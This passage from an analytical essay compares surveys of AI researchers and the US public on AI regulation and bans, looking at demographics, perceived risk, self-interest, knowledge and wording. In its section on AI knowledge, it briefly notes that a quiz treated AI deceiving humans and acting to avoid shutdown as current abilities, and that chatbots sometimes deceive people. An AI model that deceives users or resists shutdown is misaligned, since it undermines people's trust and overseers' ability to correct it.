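| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | Men | Women | All |
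|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 53% | 30% | 47% |
| US public | 15% | 7% | 11% |

An expert sample split equally between men and women would give

(53% + 30%) / 2 = 41.5%,

or about 42% instead of 47%. The gap between experts and the public would shrink from 36 points to about 31. Adjusting the public instead makes even less difference. If the public sample had contained as large a share of men as the expert sample, about 13% would have been more excited than concerned, up from 11%. Male experts still exceed men in the public by 53% to 15%, and even female experts were twice as likely as men in the public to be more excited than concerned. Gender therefore explains little of the gap in excitement.

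Age and ethnicity explain slightly more. Of the experts, 40% were under 30 and half were Asian. Among the public, young people and Asian Americans are also some of the keenest on AI. If the public had the experts' mix of ages, about 15% would have been more excited than concerned. With the experts' ethnic mix, about 18% would have been. Both figures are approximate because Pew used different age bands for the two groups and surveyed only Asian adults who speak English. Adding the three adjustments together would raise the public's figure to about 24%, half the experts' 47%.

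This evidence doesn't settle why the two groups differ on policy. In the same pair of surveys, they differed by 36 points in excitement but by only two points on whether the government would do too little to regulate AI, so an explanation of one gap may not work for the other. *Appendix B* of McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) lists the answers that Pew has broken down by gender for both groups, and regulation isn't among them.

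A different survey allows a rough estimate for bans. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults to the 2023 AIMS survey. Women were more supportive of bans on advanced AI than men of similar age, income, education, ethnicity and politics, by about 0.34 standard deviations. (The published coefficient is 0.17, but it describes a change of one standard deviation in gender, which is half the difference between a man and a woman.) In the 2024 survey of both groups, men made up 85% of the researchers and 48% of the public. If gender matters as much among researchers as in the public, the difference in make-up would account for

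(0.85 - 0.48) × 0.34 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations,

or about a fifth of the 0.60 gap on a ban. That is more than nothing, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. Education looks even less important, because Bullock and colleagues found no link between people's education and their support for slowing or banning AI.

Politics probably doesn't explain the gap either. Dreksler and colleagues ran separate regressions for each group. Among the public, people further to the right were less supportive of immediate regulation, with other characteristics held constant. Politics could therefore explain the researchers' weaker support only if the researchers were well to the right of the American public. Academics tend to lean left, so adjusting for politics might well widen the gap.

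Religion is a more plausible explanation, because religious members of the public were more supportive of restrictions and researchers may be less religious than the public. But religious researchers were more supportive of government encouragement, so religion doesn't seem to affect views the same way in both groups.

The regressions didn't include country of residence, so they can't show whether researchers in the United States have views closer to the American public's than researchers elsewhere do. Living abroad could explain part of the gap on bans, but not the gap in enthusiasm, since all of Pew's experts lived in the United States.

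Running a separate regression on each group shows how answers vary within that group, but not how much of the gap between researchers and the public would remain if the two groups had similar members. A single regression on both groups, with a variable for being a researcher, would estimate that remaining gap directly.

### Expected risks and benefits

People who expect AI to do a lot of harm have a reason to want it slowed or banned. Americans rate the risks higher than researchers do, so we would expect them to support restrictions more strongly.

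Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions better than anything else they measured. To measure perceived risk, they averaged each person's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. They measured support for slowing AI and for banning advanced forms of it in the same way, using three statements for each. Each coefficient below is the number of standard deviations by which support rises when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.

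| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | -0.18 | -0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | -0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |

Someone who scored 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale typically scored about one point higher on the seven-point scale for bans. Personal characteristics and exposure to AI explained only 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding trust raised this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

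These results allow another rough estimate. In the 2024 survey, 59% of the public and 46% of researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it, while 14% and 25% disagreed. If opinions follow a bell curve, the two groups differ by about 0.35 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.59 gives 0.21, or about a third of the gap on a ban. The true share could be larger, because one question about danger measures a person's view of the risks less reliably than four. It could also be smaller, because a link found within the public may not hold between the public and researchers. For example, a researcher might see the same danger as a member of the public but prefer a technical fix to a law.

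Trust in institutions probably explains little of the difference between the two groups. The experts Pew surveyed had slightly more confidence than the public in both the government and companies. Going by the table, greater trust in the government would increase their support for restrictions and greater trust in companies would reduce it, so the two effects would roughly cancel out.

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that fear of AI causes support for bans. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may favour a ban for that reason and then rate the risks highly to match. A general suspicion of new technology could also produce both answers. Bullock and colleagues say that they couldn't test cause and effect with these data and that experiments should come next.

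Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, may also inflate the correlation. All four statements about risk were alarming and all three about bans supported them, so people with this tendency would appear both frightened and keen on bans. One of the three statements on slowing AI was worded the other way, which should partly cancel out the effect, and the correlation with risk was weaker there (0.49, compared with 0.59 for bans). But people who expect a disaster may simply prefer bans to slowdowns. The team also checked whether a single factor could explain all the answers. It accounted for 37% of the variation, below the usual warning level of 50%, though the team accepts that this check can't rule the problem out.

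The few experiments on this question had different results. In the 2024 survey, reading that a company had no safeguards sharply reduced support for its AI project in both groups, so information about precautions can change people's opinions. But when Field gave researchers short warnings about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed. Neither experiment measured support for a law.

Expected benefits seem to matter less than expected risks. In the 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette found that 67% of adults considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 64% thought nobody should develop it before it was safe, if ever. At least 31% must have held both views. Much of the public's caution therefore can't come from a failure to see what AI could do for science.

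Expected benefits also can't explain much about views on regulating everyday AI. Pew's experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public was, but the two groups were about equally worried that regulation would be too weak.

### Careers and jobs

Researchers' careers depend on AI, while many other Americans fear that it will take their jobs. Pew's experts shared that fear much less often. If people answered out of self-interest, we would expect researchers to oppose policies that would leave them with less money or freedom and support policies that would give them more.

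The researchers' opposition to restrictions is consistent with self-interest. The 2024 survey's statement on discouraging AI mentioned taxing research and refusing to fund it, which few academics would welcome. But researchers mainly concerned with their own funding would have been much more enthusiastic about government encouragement, which would presumably bring grants. More of them opposed it than supported it, and they were barely more favorable to it than the public was.

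Few researchers work on AI with subjective experience, so they may not have expected to receive any of the money. But a ban on such AI would also affect few of them directly, and 66% opposed one. Some may have feared that a ban would spread to the AI they do work on.

People who work at companies have a more direct financial interest in AI than academics do, and some of them own shares in their employers. Pew Research Center found that people at companies were somewhat more positive about AI than academics were.

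| Answer | Experts at companies | Experts at universities | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 54% | 45% | 11% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 63% | 55% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 80% | 75% | 24% |

Experts at the two types of employer differ by five to nine points, while university experts differ from the public by 34 to 51 points. Commercial interest therefore can't explain most of the experts' optimism. But academics also have interests, such as grants, prestige and jobs for their students, so the table doesn't rule out other kinds of self-interest.

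Americans who work on AI are also more likely than other Americans to support unrestricted development. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52% of them supported it, the highest share of any group the firm listed, compared with 39% of technology workers in general. This could be self-interest, but people who like AI are also more likely to choose it as a career. Surveying students before they choose a field and again a few years later would show whether working on AI changes their opinions or whether they held those opinions already.

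Fear for one's own job explains only part of the public's caution. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that people who felt uneasy about their finances or the economy were more often anxious than hopeful about AI (49% to 23%), while those who felt confident were more often hopeful (44% to 29%). But the question measured mood rather than support for any policy, and the pattern may partly reflect some people's general pessimism.

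Differences by age count against the idea that people worry about AI because they fear for their own jobs. In Pew's survey, 59% of adults aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of those under 30, even though most people over 65 have retired. Bullock and colleagues also found that older people were more supportive of both slowing and banning AI. People on higher incomes were slightly more supportive of bans too, but they may have good reason to worry if AI threatens well-paid office work. Retired people may also fear for their children's jobs, which a survey could ask about separately.

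### What people know about AI

In 2023, more than half of the researchers surveyed attributed people's concerns about future risks largely to misunderstandings of AI research. If they are right, better-informed people should be less cautious and want less regulation.

Bryson Gillette found the opposite. It asked adults whether AI could already do things such as translate correctly or run a successful company, and scored each person out of 16.

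| Score | Share of adults | Say nobody should develop superhuman AI, or not until it is safe | Call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16) | 24% | 72% | 79% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 49% | 48% |

High scorers were also keener on strict regulation, and their favourite approach was to regulate AI like medicines. But they also saw benefits in the technology. For instance, 91% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 68% of low scorers.

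(For AI at the level of human experts, the firm gives the shares who would never allow it, or not yet, as 71%, 58% and 45%. The high scorers' answers to that question add up to 109%, so at least one figure must be wrong. About 62% in place of 71% would fit both that total and the result for all adults. High scorers would still be the most cautious, but by less.)

The quiz exaggerates the pattern because it counted people as correct if they thought AI could already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes this gets a higher score and also has a reason to be cautious, so the score partly measures fear of AI. A quiz without those questions would be a fairer test, but its results would have to be very different to support the idea that ignorance causes the public's caution.

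Feeling knowledgeable is associated with the opposite view. Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 39% of daily AI users and 39% of people with low quiz scores. High scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. Using AI, feeling like an expert and knowing what AI can do are evidently different, so a survey that measures only one may give a misleading picture of how knowledge affects opinion.

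Frequent AI users differ from other people much more in how they feel about AI than in their views on regulation. Navigator Research found that frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI (40% to 26%), while people who used it rarely or never were far more anxious than hopeful (58% to 11%). Yet frequent users were almost as likely as adults in general to want more regulation, so they resemble Pew's experts.

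How often people use AI may matter more for their views on bans. In the 2024 survey, members of the public who used generative AI more were less supportive of a ban, and researchers used it far more often than the public did, so use could account for some of the gap. But Bullock and colleagues found no clear link between support for bans and how often people used AI or came across news about it, after accounting for age, gender and other personal characteristics. Among researchers, use didn't predict views on any government policy. The causation could also run the other way, since people who fear AI may avoid using it.

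Defenders of the ignorance explanation can fairly reply that knowing about AI products isn't technical expertise. Someone can know that chatbots sometimes deceive people without knowing how a company trains them, why the deception happens or how hard it would be to prevent. Knowledge might even increase caution at first and reduce it later. A beginner may become more cautious after learning that AI can deceive people, while a specialist may become more relaxed after years of fixing faulty systems. None of the polls of the public could detect this pattern, because they included few specialists and asked no technical questions.

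But researchers can have technical expertise without knowing much about risk or policy. Most of the researchers in Field's survey had barely heard of one of the central ideas in AI safety. A researcher who designs better image generators may know little about how regulators test medicines or inspect power stations. If learning more about risk and policy would change opinions, it might do so in both groups and bring them closer together.

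### What people picture when they read "ban"

A short statement about a ban leaves readers to imagine most of the details. If researchers tend to picture the police closing a university laboratory, while the public tends to picture a company taking a product off the market, the two groups could give opposite answers even though they want much the same law.

Country also matters. Bullock and colleagues contrast the European Union, whose AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of live facial recognition, with Japan, which was leaning towards lighter rules. A researcher in Paris, a researcher in Tokyo and an American may therefore each mean something different by "regulation".

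The two groups disagreed about which tasks require subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI could match humans at various tasks without it. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, act as a judge or write a complex book, while most researchers thought none of the tasks would require it. Many members of the public might therefore see a ban on AI with subjective experience as a way to keep AI out of courtrooms and therapy. Most researchers would expect the ban to leave AI judges and therapists legal, so they would have one less reason to support it.

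Both groups gave a median answer of 60% when asked how likely it was that people could tell whether an AI had subjective experience. This gives little support to the idea that researchers oppose a ban because they think nobody could tell which systems it covered. The groups may still have drawn different conclusions from the same doubt, which could lead a cautious person to support banning any system that might qualify and someone who wants a workable law to oppose any ban.

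If vague wording causes much of the gap, the gap should shrink when a question gives more detail. The experiment on safeguards partly tests this. When the description of a company's project didn't mention safeguards, researchers were 12 points more likely than the public to support it. When it said there were none, the difference was one point. This fits the idea that researchers had assumed competent precautions and the public hadn't. But when the description said safeguards were in place, researchers were still eight points more likely to support the project, so different assumptions about safeguards can't explain the whole gap.

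No survey has asked both groups what they think a ban would stop. An open question such as "What would become illegal under this law?" would take a minute to answer and could show to what extent the two groups are judging the same policy.

### Surveys that could separate the explanations

The most useful new survey would ask researchers and the public the same questions in the same week. AI and the politics around it changed so much in 2026 that two surveys a few months apart could differ for that reason alone. The questions should cover several kinds of AI, from current chatbots to superintelligence, as well as risks, benefits, and respondents' own jobs and their family's jobs. Both groups should also take the same quiz, with technical questions and questions about products. An analysis of both groups together could then estimate how much of the gap on each policy is associated with each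 factor.

Experiments would help identify why the two groups differ. A survey team could give a random half of each group a page describing exactly what a proposed ban covers, who enforces it and when it ends. If the gap between the groups were much smaller among people given the page, different ideas of what the ban involves would be an important cause. Another random half could read evidence about a particular risk. If their view of the risk changed but their support for a ban didn't, something else would probably explain the correlation between the two.

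Limiting the comparison to researchers who live in the United States would remove most of the uncertainty about how much of the gap is due to country. If the gap in support for a ban were 16 points for all researchers but 5 for those in the United States, most of it would be due to differences between countries. Many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere, so the survey should also include a question about where they grew up.

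Staff at frontier companies should be counted separately because they have the greatest financial stake in AI and also know the strongest systems best. If they opposed restrictions much more than academics with similar views of the risks, self-interest would be a likely explanation, whereas inside knowledge would be a better one if they supported restrictions more. The 2024 survey included far too few industry researchers to make this comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, a survey would need about 175 people from frontier companies and as many academics. At the 2024 response rate, that means inviting about 2,800 frontier-company staff. Many of them no longer publish their work, so a survey team would probably need the companies' help to reach them, and would have to convince them that their bosses would never see their answers.
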